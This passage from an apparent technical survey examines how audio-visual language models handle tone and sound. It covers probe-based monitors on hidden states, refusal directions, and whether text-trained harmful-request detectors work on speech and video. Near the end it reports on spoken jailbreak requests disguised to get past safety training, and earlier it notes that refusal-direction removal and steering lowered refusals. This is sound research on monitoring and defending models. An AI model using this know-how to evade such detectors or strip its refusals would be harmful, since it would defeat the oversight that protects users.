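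*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this unprompted case in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, using probes on hidden states averaged over all audio positions. Age, gender and emotion were easy to decode in layers 0 to 6. They became harder to decode from layer 7, where the models' grasp of the speaker's intent improved sharply, and could barely be decoded by the end of the network. The study then used synthetic child voices to ask questions that are riskier to answer for a child than for an adult, such as how to fix a broken lamp. Only 5 of 70 replies from Qwen2.5-Omni and 3 of 70 from Kimi-Audio took the speaker's age into account.

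Fine-tuning layers 0 to 14 on other topics raised these counts to 68 and 69. The team scored replies on a scale where 0 is what a model gets by ignoring the voice and 1 means that every reply suits the speaker. The same fine-tuning raised Kimi-Audio's score for age to 0.92, but retraining only layers 15 to 27 left it at 0.03. With only those later layers retrained, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.75 for age but 0.02 for emotion. Enough information about age therefore reached layer 15 of Qwen2.5-Omni for the later layers to use, but those layers could not learn to act on emotion. When nobody asks about the tone, the failure to use it seems to arise at least partly in the first half of the network, before the late layers where *Represented but Ignored* found its signal.

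### Describing the sound before answering

If a model has information about a sound but doesn't use it, asking for a description first might help. An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, tested this idea on seven omni-modal models. They began with a measure called token-level modality alignment. For each audio or visual token $j$, it takes the hidden state at the last layer and finds the most similar token in the model's response:

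$$s_j=\max_k\cos\bigl(h_j^{\text{input}},\,h_k^{\text{response}}\bigr).$$

Audio and visual tokens generally scored lower than text tokens, and they received much less attention. But text unrelated to the question also scored high, so the measure partly reflects how much a state resembles language. It is also an indirect measure of access, because no other position receives the last layer's output at an audio token.

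An and colleagues used a masking test to check whether the measure picks out tokens that matter. They sorted each input's audio and visual tokens into low, middle and high alignment, set one group to zero at every layer while the model read the prompt, and had it respond again. Accuracy on the benchmark questions fell, most of all when the high-alignment tokens were missing, but the models could describe what they had seen and heard almost as well as before. The researchers conclude that the models retain knowledge they fail to express in their answers. However, a description counted as successful if it contained any one of the expected content elements, while an answer was either right or wrong. A description could lose most of its detail and still pass, so the test probably overstates how much knowledge survived.

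When the models described the input in words and then answered using both the description and the original input, performance improved by 7.29 percent on average. On speech questions, this raised Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's score from 39.6 to 52.5 percent, whereas asking it to reason step by step raised it only to 40.0. The models could therefore recover much of the information they needed from their own processing, but not all of it. Correct descriptions of the sound from the benchmark raised accuracy by 13 points in one comparison, while the models' own descriptions raised it by at most 8. Replacing the original input with the description made the answers worse.

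The description might still omit the sarcasm. The main experiments prompted models to transcribe speech word for word and to mention tone only if it was strongly marked, as in shouting or crying. A dry "yes, go ahead" would probably appear without any mention of tone, giving the agent a second reason to take it literally. The operator would need to ask in the prompt how the speaker said it.

### "A probe finds it, so the model knows it"

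This inference assumes that the probe detects the tone itself, that the model's later layers can use the information the probe detects, and that they do use it when answering the question asked.

*Represented but Ignored* addresses part of the worry about the probe with a control task adopted from John Hewitt and Percy Liang. The researchers shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If it still succeeds, it is powerful enough to fit arbitrary labels. Shuffling reduced the measured information to about zero bits. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and everything that accompanies them, so a probe that detects loudness instead of emotion would pass this check too. Some of the features that contributed most to the emotion answers did track loudness, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.73 on CREMA-D in two models. Only better-matched recordings can rule out loudness as the explanation.

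A probe's accuracy, even when perfect, may reflect the recording more than the model. Probes on encoders with random weights reached 0.38 to 0.60 accuracy on the four emotions, because an untrained network still passes on much of the sound. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, Li, Dong and Vesal (2026) used recordings of volunteers reading neutral sentences aloud in an experiment where they held a hand in ice water, or in warm water as a control. A probe on the first encoder layer of Qwen2.5-Omni could tell whether a speaker was in pain with 74.1 percent balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally. A classifier that used only standard acoustic measurements reached 65.7 percent. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the pain signal faded through the encoder and the language model, so little of it reached the layers that compose the answer. All seven models in the study, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, performed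 at chance when asked whether a speaker was in pain.

Models may still not use information about tone that survives to the late layers. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) played models the same sentences in seven styles, including whispering and laughing. A probe identified the style with 78 to 80 percent accuracy throughout Qwen2-Audio's language model. When asked to describe the tone, the model was right 19.7 percent of the time, barely above the 14.3 percent expected from guessing. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe's accuracy fell to about 74 percent by the last layer, yet the model named the style correctly 53.7 percent of the time. Qwen2-Audio thus made less use of tone, even though its tone was more decodable. Some of the gap between probe accuracy and description accuracy may come from sorting free descriptions into seven categories, but both models were scored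 the same way. Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's better descriptions to its training to produce speech as well as text, which favors keeping track of how things sound.

These probes averaged over the audio positions of Qwen2.5-Omni, as did the probes whose accuracy fell almost to chance in the study with the child voices. The results probably disagree mostly because whispering and laughter are much more distinctive than the difference between a sad and a fearful synthetic voice. It is unknown where a sarcastic remark would fall between these extremes.

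Defenders of probing can point out that if editing a direction changes the answer, the model can evidently read that direction. This is a good reply to the objection that probes find patterns the network ignores, but steering results don't show whether the model uses the direction in an unedited run. Removing a signal gives better evidence about that. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, switched off the neurons most associated with one emotion in three models, including Qwen2.5-Omni. Recognition of that emotion suffered most, while recognition of the others largely survived. So these models use some of what they encode about emotion when the task is to recognise it. The experiment does not show whether an agent would use that information when deciding about a payment.

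### When the probe fires and the agent pays anyway

The probe is still useful when the agent does not use the tone in its answer. To stop the payment, the operator only needs to know that the remark was probably sarcastic, and a probe can detect this from the agent's hidden states. The monitor adds most in this case, because if the agent always acted on the tone, its answers would already be safe without a probe. A sensible rule is to hold the payment whenever the probe fires and the agent reports an approval, and to have a person or a slower monitor listen to minute seven.

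The probe should read from the positions of the remark, in fairly early layers of the language model, because subtle cues tend to fade with depth. The last position before the answer works less well unless the prompt asks about tone. If the operator wants to predict what the agent will do, however, that last position is better, because a signal near the answer is more likely to affect it.

The operator can also find out why the agent ignored the cue by using the written reference from *Represented but Ignored*. The operator gives the agent the call again, with a note that the speaker at minute seven sounds sarcastic. If the agent now answers "no", it can act on sarcasm described in words, and the fault lies in how it processes or uses the voice. If it still answers "yes", it may not treat sarcasm as a reason to withhold payment, and a better audio encoder would not help. Other faults can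 also make a model ignore tone, such as giving the picture more weight than the sound. Similarly, a model can detect that a spoken request is risky and fulfil it anyway.

The software could also make the note a permanent repair by always passing the probe's result to the agent as text. Li and colleagues similarly added measurements of the voice to the prompt, and the models became up to 32 points better at telling which of two clips came from a speaker in pain. But models often rely on text over sound when the two conflict. If the probe mistook a tired customer for a sarcastic one, the agent would probably follow the note and refuse a genuine approval. Sending the alarm to someone who can listen to the recording keeps the probe's mistakes from determining the agent's decision.

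## Where sound and picture meet inside the model

An agent may overlook the tone of an off-camera remark because of what is on screen. If the customer is smiling and nodding while someone else says "yes, go ahead", the picture suggests approval. An agent that relies mostly on the picture will give the same answer whether the remark was sincere or sarcastic.

A model shows modality dominance when one kind of input decides its answer even though another is better evidence for the question. Relying heavily on pictures can be sensible. A model asked for the colour of a car should ignore the soundtrack, and in a noisy recording of a guitarist, the picture may be the best guide to what is playing. Ordinary videos rarely show whether a model is relying on pictures sensibly, because a barking dog is usually visible and a model that guesses sounds from pictures will usually be right. A proper test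 needs videos in which sound and picture disagree, and questions that make clear which one the model should use.

Selvakumar and colleagues give the example of a street scene in which a blue car and a woman walking a dog are visible but silent, while an ambulance siren sounds off screen. When asked to describe what can be seen and heard, a model with this fault reports a car engine and a barking dog and leaves out the siren.

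### Answers when sound and picture disagree

An early benchmark, *AVHBench* (2024), found that audio-visual models were more prone to inventing sounds than sights. But its conflicts between sound and picture may have been too mild. Selvakumar and colleagues note that on questions where the picture was meant to suggest a false sound, models scored 75.6 percent with the picture and 73.0 percent without it, so the picture hardly misled them.

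Replacing the whole soundtrack creates a stronger conflict. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) collected 658 clips in which the source of the sound is visible. They made a copy of each clip with the sound of something else, such as a dog barking over video of a church bell, then asked separately what the clip showed and what could be heard. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on their benchmark, MMA-Bench.

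| Model | Sound, original clips | Sound, swapped clips | Picture, original clips | Picture, swapped clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 25.0 | 97.9 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 57.4 | 14.6 | 92.9 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 46.6 | 25.2 | 76.7 | 58.7 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 36.1 | 18.5 | 56.4 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, fine-tuned | 88.1 | 79.8 | 94.7 | 94.4 |

These questions have right answers, so the drop in accuracy on swapped sounds reflects visual dominance rather than a reasonable preference for the picture. The larger Qwen3-Omni beat the older 7-billion-parameter model on everything except the swapped sounds, where it did much worse. When the researchers replaced the soundtrack with silence, Qwen2.5-Omni still named the "sound" correctly in about half of the clips (the paper gives both 46.6 and 54.4 percent), evidently from the picture.

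The last row shows that the architecture can keep sound and picture separate. Fine-tuning the model on about 13,000 videos, most with swapped soundtracks, raised its accuracy on swapped sounds from 25 to 80 percent. On silent clips, accuracy on the sound question fell to 16 percent, which is an improvement because there was nothing to hear. The training clips closely resembled the test clips, but accuracy also rose from 71.7 to 79.9 percent on the AVHBench questions that test whether the picture makes the model report absent sounds.

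Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, measured which input models prefer when none has priority. They gave ten models a sentence, a still image and a sound that each pointed to a different answer, and asked what the example was "mainly about". Eight models chose the image more than half of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72 percent of cases and the text in only 7 percent. The other two models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the text in 52 percent of cases. Every model chose the sound less than 21 percent of the time, and when only text and sound competed, every model favoured the text.

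These figures alone don't show a fault, because a person might also say that such an example is mainly about its picture. But sound came last in nearly every comparison, which fits the MMA-Bench results and the earlier finding that a contradictory transcript can override a recording.

### Sounds that never reach the description

Selvakumar and colleagues looked for the point inside the model where information about the siren is lost. They used 500 videos from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube clips with human-written descriptions of their sounds. For the mismatched half, they paired each picture with a soundtrack whose description was as unlike it as possible. A language model scored how faithfully each of Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's descriptions reported the sounds by comparing it with the reference. These scores correlated at 0.82 with human ratings.

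The model scored 60 percent on matched clips and 23 percent on mismatched ones, far below the 61.4 percent that the logit lens had recovered from its audio tokens. Two other models had similar gaps on mismatched clips. MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 22.1 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for the logit lens, and VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 34.1 percent, compared with 59.9 percent.

The two scores are not strictly comparable. The lens score measures recall, so it rises when the right sounds appear among the decoded words, with no penalty for wrong words. The description score also deducts points for invented sounds, which are common when the picture is misleading. Part of the gap therefore comes from the scoring, and scoring the descriptions for recall alone would show how much.

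Attention knockout gives better evidence that the sound was available. The researchers asked the model to describe only what it heard, and stopped the generated words from drawing on the video tokens across nine layers at a time. On mismatched clips, blocking the video in the final layers improved the sound score by about 50 percent in relative terms and brought it close to the level for matched clips. In one example from VideoLLaMA 2.1, a dog chases a chicken while the soundtrack contains typing. The ordinary description reported barking, and the one produced with the video blocked reported a keyboard. (The prompt for the ordinary description had also asked about the picture, so this pair is an illustration and not a controlled test.)

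Blocking the sound instead of the video lowered the sound score on mismatched clips by up to half, again mostly in the last layers. On matched clips the score fell by only about 10 percent, because the model could use the picture instead. In MiniCPM-o, blocking the video helped less, possibly because information moves into the text over more than nine layers.

To find out where the bias came from, the team compared Qwen2.5-Omni with its base model, Qwen2.5-VL, which has no audio input. They gave the base model the same video and Qwen2.5-Omni's description so far, then checked how it ranked Qwen2.5-Omni's next word. For words about sounds, that word was the base model's top prediction 66 percent of the time and among its top three 85 percent of the time. One video showed a helicopter over a city, but its audio contained a baby crying and a child speaking, with no helicopter sound. The base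 model predicted Qwen2.5-Omni's words about the helicopter's sound but not its words about the child speaking.

The 85 percent figure probably understates what the sound contributed. The base model was given the beginning of the description, and any language model can often finish a phrase once it has started. The average also includes the matched clips, where the picture does predict the sound. Even so, the comparison is consistent with the fine-tuning result on MMA-Bench, and both suggest that the bias comes largely from training.

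### From the recording to the question to the answer

Suharitdamrong and colleagues studied the same 3-billion-parameter model but had it answer multiple-choice questions about people talking in unaltered videos. A typical question is what the man in the blue shirt says just before he puts on a red jacket. The model needs the picture to find the right moment and the sound to identify what was said.

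They found one main route, in which sound and picture exchange information in the early to middle layers. The question tokens then collect information from both in the middle layers, and the last position takes it from the question tokens in the late layers. Cutting the last position's direct connection to the recording made almost no difference. *Map the Flow* had found much the same route in models for silent video. Answers to questions about what a person was doing depended almost entirely on the video, while answers to questions about what someone said depended on both sound and video.

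On the questions that most required combining the two inputs, much more information moved from picture to sound than the other way. The researchers suggest that this follows from the order of the tokens. Within each time window, the picture tokens come before the audio tokens, so information can pass from picture to sound but not back. A probe on the audio tokens may therefore detect something that came from the picture. In the recorded call, a probe for approval could respond to the customer's nod even though it reads only audio positions.

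The collecting point also depends on how the prompt is arranged. In a second set of tests, the prompt contained separate images and sound clips, and the model had to match one reference item to four candidates. When the reference came after the question, information collected at the reference tokens. Information also passed from the candidates to the letters of the answer options. If an operator puts the instruction before the recording, the instruction's tokens will contain nothing about the recording, because the forward-only rule prevents them from drawing on later tokens. The collecting point must come later, and the operator would have to locate it by knockout.

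### Attention sinks and spent tokens

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no other position has useful information. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, one sink appears in the system prompt by layer 15. Others appear abruptly at layer 31, mostly at the first visual token of a frame. Both kinds have hidden states with unusually large norms and extreme values in the same three dimensions.

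These visual sinks explain the late rise in attention to video, which Suharitdamrong and colleagues could block without lowering accuracy (42.24 to 42.52 percent).

An unchanged average could hide gains on some questions and losses on others, but a second experiment makes this less of a concern. Suharitdamrong and colleagues deleted all audio and video tokens after layer 26 of 36, and the question text (apart from the answer options) after layer 29. On 1,047 questions from another benchmark, WorldSense, accuracy went from 45.75 to 46.23 percent, and no category changed by more than seven points. On their main benchmark, prompt processing time fell by about 9 percent.

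Developers who adopt this shortcut would also remove the late hidden states that a monitor might read. Those states are a poor place to monitor multiple-choice answers anyway. Selvakumar and colleagues decoded recognisable sound words mainly from the last five layers, by which point the model could answer multiple-choice questions without the audio tokens. Decoding "siren" from an audio token in those layers shows that the model encoded the siren, but the answer may no longer have depended on that token.

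### The disagreement about depth

Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that models integrate sound and picture in their deep layers, where the picture dominates. Suharitdamrong and colleagues find that integration happens in the middle layers, and that no useful information flows out of the recording after that. They suggest that the apparent late integration in captioning may reflect attention to sink tokens, but acknowledge that captioning may use a different route.

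Sinks can explain high late attention to video, but they explain the knockout result poorly. Blocking the model's access to tokens without useful content might disturb its output, but that would be more likely to spoil a description than to correct it.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which the model can choose only by comparing the recording with the options in the question. When it writes a description, the model has to keep naming new things. After "I hear the sound of", for example, the next word most likely comes from the recording.

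*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* supports this explanation. It splits the score, or logit, of each generated word $y_t$ into parts:

$$\ell(y_t)=C_V+C_A+C_Q+C_G+C_K+E.$$

The first four terms are what attention brings to the predicting position from the video, the audio, the prompt and the text written so far. $C_K$ collects fixed bias terms and anything read from before the recording, and $E$ is the direct contribution of the position's own input. (The paper also tracks a small rounding error.)

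The researchers made 50 swapped clips and had nine models caption them. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, words for the event that could only be heard received 5.90 from the audio positions and 0.00 from the video positions. Words for the visible event received 0.19 from the audio and 8.32 from the video. This model's words therefore draw directly on the recording when it writes a caption, which hardly happened in the multiple-choice tests. The totals combine all layers, so they don't show how deep in the network this happens. They also don't show why a model mentions a sound at all. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned the heard event in 28 of the 50 captions, while the 4-billion-parameter video-SALMONN 2 Pro mentioned it in only two.

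The choice of clips matters too, because the picture seldom contradicts the sound in unaltered videos, which leaves late layers little to suppress. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also ran their route-tracing knockouts only on questions the model had answered correctly. That is sensible for finding the routes an answer depends on, but it excludes every case in which the picture led the model to a wrong answer.

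Yan and colleagues used conflicting inputs and trained probes on the last position before the answer to predict which input the model would follow. The probes did little better than chance in the first 30 percent of the layers, improved sharply between 40 and 70 percent of the way through, and declined after 80 percent. This fits the middle-layer account, but the task was again multiple choice with still images. The probes also show only where in the layers the outcome becomes readable, and the sound could have lost its influence earlier.

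An experiment on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B could settle most of this. A researcher would give the model the same swapped clips twice, asking it once to describe the sound and once to pick the sound from four options, one of which matches the picture. For each question, the researcher would stop the text tokens from attending to the video from layer 31 onwards, first blocking the whole video, then only the sinks, then everything except the sinks. The researcher would measure the probability of "siren", or of its letter in the multiple-choice question, on every clip, including those the model gets wrong.

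If blocking the video helps only the descriptions, the task explains the disagreement. If it helps both, the mismatched clips explain it. If blocking the sinks alone brings the siren back into the descriptions, Suharitdamrong and colleagues are right about captioning as well. If nothing changes, the earlier improvement must have come from layers before 31, which the nine-layer windows also covered. The first outcome seems most likely on present evidence, though the mismatched clips may also contribute.

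### What an attention map can show

Attention sinks are one reason to distrust a plot of the agent's attention over the recording when an operator wants to check whether the agent used the remark at minute seven.

Attention can also move to the right input without improving the answer. In the MMA-Bench study, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni 7B paid more attention to audio tokens when the question was about sound than when it was about the picture. Swapping the soundtrack increased this difference but lowered accuracy on the sound question from 47 to 25 percent. An attention plot would therefore suggest that the model was relying more on the audio in the condition where it made more mistakes.

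The opposite error is also common. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* compared several attention scores with the effect of silencing the sound or blacking out the video. For 464 of 543 words from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, removing the video had the larger effect. The attention scores agreed with the removal test on about 85 percent of words, which is no better than always answering "video". Of the 79 words that depended more on the sound, the attention scores identified at most 11 percent, while the decomposition of word scores identified 54 percent.

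Removal tests can also miss the contribution of the input they remove. When the researchers silenced the soundtrack, the audio contribution to words naming the source of a sound fell by 0.66 on average, but the video contribution rose by 0.69, so the total score barely moved. An operator who saw only the total would conclude that the sound had played no part. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, silence raised the average score of the original words, so it was not a neutral replacement for the soundtrack.

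The preference probes of Yan and colleagues are a more promising signal than attention. On AVHBench, without further training, they detected sounds that models had wrongly inferred from the picture or text, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 across three models. Probes on the first layer performed at chance. The test included only questions whose correct answer was "no", and it didn't compare the probes with the model's own confidence in its answer, which requires no probe and might work as well.

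The most direct way to check the payment agent is to replace the footage of the customer smiling at minute seven with footage of the same customer sitting still, keep the soundtrack, and run the call again. If the agent's "yes" becomes a "no", the smile had been outweighing the voice. If the answer stays "yes", the picture at that moment probably wasn't the reason, and the operator would have to look at how the agent handles tone of voice.

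## Whether detectors trained on text work on speech and video

A developer would like one detector to catch a harmful request whether the user types it, says it aloud or films it. Labelled text is by far the easiest training material to find. The largest text dataset that *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) uses to build and test detectors has 41,800 examples, while the only purpose-made dataset of harmful speech it uses has 350.

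Detectors trained on text might work on speech and video because of how omni-modal models are built. Adapters map sound and images into the input space of a language model, which has usually learned from text to refuse harmful requests. If the model represents a harmful request the same way whether it arrives as text, speech or video, a detector trained on text should also work on the other two.

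However, vectors can share a space and still lie in different parts of it. Suppose a linear detector scores the hidden state of a written request as $s_{\text{text}} = w^{\top}h_{\text{text}}+b$. The state for the same request spoken aloud can be split into

$$h_{\text{speech}} = h_{\text{text}} + m + e,$$

where $m$ is the average difference between speech and text, and $e$ is whatever else differs for this particular request. The detector's score is then

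$$s_{\text{speech}} = s_{\text{text}} + w^{\top}m + w^{\top}e.$$

The term $w^{\top}m$ moves the scores of all spoken requests by the same amount. Harmful requests still rank above harmless ones if they did in text, but the old threshold will flag too many or too few. A developer can correct the threshold with a few recordings. The term $w^{\top}e$ changes the ranking, so changing the threshold cannot fix it. If the harm lies in the tone of voice, $s_{\text{text}}$ was already wrong, because the written version leaves out the tone.

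### Refusal directions in pictures and video

A refusal direction is a direction in hidden-state space along which a model moves when it declines a request. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether directions computed from text also work for images and video. They collected harmful written requests that a model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and recorded the hidden state at the last input token. The direction is the difference between the two averages,

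$$d = \mu_{\text{ref}}-\mu_{\text{acc}}, \qquad \hat d = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

They first used it to push each state further in whichever direction it already leaned:

$$\bar h = h+\alpha\,(h^{\top}\hat d)\,\hat d.$$

At most layers, steering made three models refuse to caption harmful images more often than harmless ones. But it also caused many false refusals. Steering Gemma 3 at layer 10 made it refuse 96.4 percent of harmless images.

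The cause was an offset like $w^{\top}m$. Image inputs had a large component along the refusal direction whatever they showed, so the steering pushed harmless images towards refusal too. To estimate this component, the researchers gave the model plain images in random colours and averaged the resulting states. Their method, MARS, subtracts that average $\mu_{\text{neu}}$ and steers along

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl((h-\mu_{\text{neu}})^{\top}\hat d\bigr)\,\hat d.$$

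The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so MARS changes the state only if the input leans further towards refusal than a plain coloured image does. MARS chooses the layer using written examples and the coloured images, so it needs no harmful pictures or videos. The table shows refusal rates before and after applying MARS.

| Model | Harmful images | Harmless images | Harmful video requests |
|---|---|---|---|
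| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | – |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% |

Qwen3-VL's gain of 59.4 percentage points on video is strong evidence that something useful carries over from text. InternVL is the main exception. The text direction worked well on its images, but the model still answered 88 percent of the harmful video requests. A competing method trained on multimodal examples made it refuse 77 percent of them. MARS also lowered Qwen3.5's score on a general exam benchmark from 50.8 to 38.2 percent.

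Subtracting the average is essential, because without it Molmo2 refused 99.2 percent of harmless images and InternVL refused 63.9 percent. D'Incà and colleagues also report that the subtraction separates harmful from harmless images better, but they measure separation by cosine similarity. Removing a large shared component shortens the vectors, which tends to spread out their cosine similarities. The projection that MARS uses puts the images in the same order with or without the subtraction, so the subtraction mainly fixes the threshold.

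These results are for steering. The ReLU step works like a detector, but the study reports how often models refused, not how often that step was right. The study did not test sound, and its video results cover only harmful requests, so they give no false-alarm rate.

### A direct test on speech

The closest equivalent for sound is Foo and Lee (2026), *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. They used a speech synthesiser to read out 588 harmful requests and, for each, a harmless question on the same subject. They measured how strongly a model leans towards refusal with a score, $G$. Like the tone score in *Represented but Ignored*, $G$ compares two groups of words. It is higher when the model favours words that open refusals, such as "Sorry", over words that open compliant answers, such as "Sure", for its first output token.

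In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the refusal direction at layer 16 lowered the average $G$ for harmful speech from 6.85 to −0.25. Removing the corresponding direction at the adapter's output changed the average by only 0.013. This difference supports the premise that audio-language models inherit much of their refusal behaviour from the text model.

The researchers then computed the direction from written versions of the prompts and removed it while the model processed speech. This had 99 percent of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. When the model processed written prompts, removing the speech direction had 73 percent of the effect of removing the text direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76 (an angle of about 40 degrees), so they overlap substantially but are not the same.

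The 99 percent figure does not mean that a text-trained detector would be 99 percent as accurate on speech. Removing a direction also removes any constant offset along it, so the experiment could not reveal a misplaced threshold. The recordings were also synthetic voices reading text prompts word for word, and the model may have relied on something like an internal transcript. That would be enough to detect harmful words but would not help with tone. Phrasing also contributed to the result, because the harmless questions came from templates. With naturally phrased harmless requests, removing the direction lowered $G$ by only 1.79.

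Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, were more pessimistic about directions computed from speech. They tried two kinds on Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, and both made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. They concluded that safety steering should use directions computed from written refusals such as "I cannot assist with that".

One of the two failures may have a simpler explanation. That direction is the average harmless state minus the average harmful state, so adding it makes later layers process a harmful request more like a harmless one, which could itself reduce refusals. The other direction, from compliant to refusing responses, doesn't have this problem but also failed. However, Foo and Lee raised $G$ for harmless requests by 7.24 with a direction computed from speech, so the failure is not general to audio-language models.

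### Detectors built on shared layers

Verma and colleagues looked for the layers where different kinds of input are most alike. For $N$ pairs of texts $a_i$ and their counterparts $b_i$, such as translations or recordings, they computed

$$U=\frac1N\sum_i\cos(a_i,b_i)-\frac1{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(a_i,b_j).$$

The score is high when a recording's hidden state resembles that of its own transcript more than those of other transcripts. In LLaMA-Omni, an audio-language model with 32 layers, the score peaked at layer 21. A small classifier applied to that layer's hidden states, averaged over all tokens, identified harmful speech with 82.0 to 98.9 percent accuracy across nine sets of recordings.

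Training a classifier on speech or images is often the practical solution, but it is not transfer from text. The researchers used the shared layers to decide where in the model to read, then trained the audio classifier on synthesised speech and the image classifier on pairs of images and questions. If the harm is in the words, a developer can avoid the transfer problem by using a synthesiser to turn labelled text into labelled speech.

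The accuracy figures are also a poor measure of false alarms, because most of the benchmarks contain only harmful requests. The lowest figure, 82.0 percent, came from a benchmark that includes harmless text.

The same study did test transfer between languages. After training on about half of 73 languages and ciphers, its classifier reached an average of 81.9 percent on the rest. But a classifier trained only on ordinary English performed close to chance on requests rewritten as computer code until it had seen a few examples, so even a change of format within text can defeat a detector. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, a 2026 study, probes trained only on English worked less well in languages with fewer resources when the harmless examples resembled harmful ones.

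A later system, also named *OmniGuard* (2025), is a family of separate guard models that process the inputs directly and don't use the monitored model's hidden states.

### Similar states that the model uses differently

Researchers often cite the similarity between speech and text states as evidence that a model treats them alike. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, tested this by asking four models the same questions in writing and in synthesised speech. They matched the speech tokens to the text tokens and compared the two sets of states, $X$ and $Y$, using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

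$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle HKH,\,HLH\rangle}{\lVert HKH\rVert\,\lVert HLH\rVert},\qquad K=XX^{\top},\quad L=YY^{\top}.$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarity between each pair of speech states, $L$ does the same for text, and $H$ subtracts averages. CKA is therefore high when the similarities among speech states follow the same pattern as the similarities among text states.

In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, speech and text were most clearly aligned in the middle layers. But a high CKA score does not mean a text detector will work there. If every speech state were a rotated copy of its text counterpart, CKA would be 1, yet the detector's direction $w$ would point the wrong way. CKA also ignores any constant offset, so it cannot show whether a threshold set on text will work on speech.

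The model's answers to text and speech often differed despite the alignment. On a set of reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7 percent from text and 59.9 percent from speech. The researchers measured the correct answer's lead over its competitor at each layer. In the last six layers, the lead was larger in the text run for the 233 questions that the model got right only from text, and larger in the speech run for the 107 that it got right only from speech. Some difference near the output is almost inevitable when the questions are sorted by outcome, so this result shows roughly where the two runs separate but not why.

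Qwen2-Audio lacked even the middle-layer alignment. On general-knowledge questions, CKA never exceeded 0.07 in speech layers 10 to 21, and the model scored 43 points lower when given speech instead of text. A text-trained detector that works on Qwen2.5-Omni may therefore fail on Qwen2-Audio, even though both come from the same company.

Hsu and colleagues also ran a test on text alone to imitate the redundancy of speech, which spreads each word over many tokens. When they repeated every word in the questions, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell steadily:

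| Questions | Each word once | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 73.9% | 67.4% | 57.3% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning | 62.4% | 56.2% | 55.4% | 53.5% |

The test shows that the same content can become harder for a model to use when it takes up more tokens, but it greatly exaggerates the problem for real speech. At 25 tokens per second, speech uses seven or eight times as many tokens as its transcript, yet the model scored only about 3 points lower on general knowledge with speech than with text. Qwen2.5-Omni was trained on a lot of speech and presumably on very little text with every word repeated eight times.

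*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares the components that three models rely on when they do the same five tasks with still images and with text, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a written list. On average, only 18 percent of the components were common to both forms. The overlap was close to zero at the tokens of the picture or list, 12 percent at the question and 38 percent at the position that produces the answer.

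They then swapped parts of the text and image circuits. Swapping the parts at the question or the answer reduced performance only slightly, so the different components there had much the same function. Swapping the parts at the picture or list reduced performance to the level of randomly chosen components. Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern for text and sound.

The picture's states came to resemble text in later layers, after the model had already passed on most of their content. When Nikankin and colleagues copied these later states back into earlier layers, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about a third of the gap between pictures and text.

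These results suggest using a text-trained detector at the question or the last position, where the model processes different inputs most similarly. Sarcasm in the recorded call is harder to detect this way, because subtle vocal cues are usually easiest to detect in early layers at the positions of the remark, where a text-trained detector is least likely to work.

### Harmful speech that the model answers anyway

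A detector is most useful when the model fails to refuse. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined such failures in six audio-language models, using spoken requests disguised to get past safety training. For each model, they collected harmful requests that it had answered and harmless ones that it had answered safely. They then trained a separate linear probe on each layer's hidden state at the last input token and measured AUROC on held-out examples.

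The researchers also estimated the model's tendency to refuse at each layer. They applied the logit lens as the model wrote its answer and added up the probabilities of words that begin refusals. In the middle and late layers, the probes increasingly separated harmful from harmless requests, while the probability of refusal stayed near zero. They call this mismatch the risk-to-refusal gap.

The low refusal probability is unsurprising because the test included only requests that the models answered. The probes still worked, which is more informative, but they may have detected more than harmful meaning. Some of the harmful recordings contained altered sound or several speakers. If the harmless ones were plain synthesised prompts, a probe could have relied partly on that difference.

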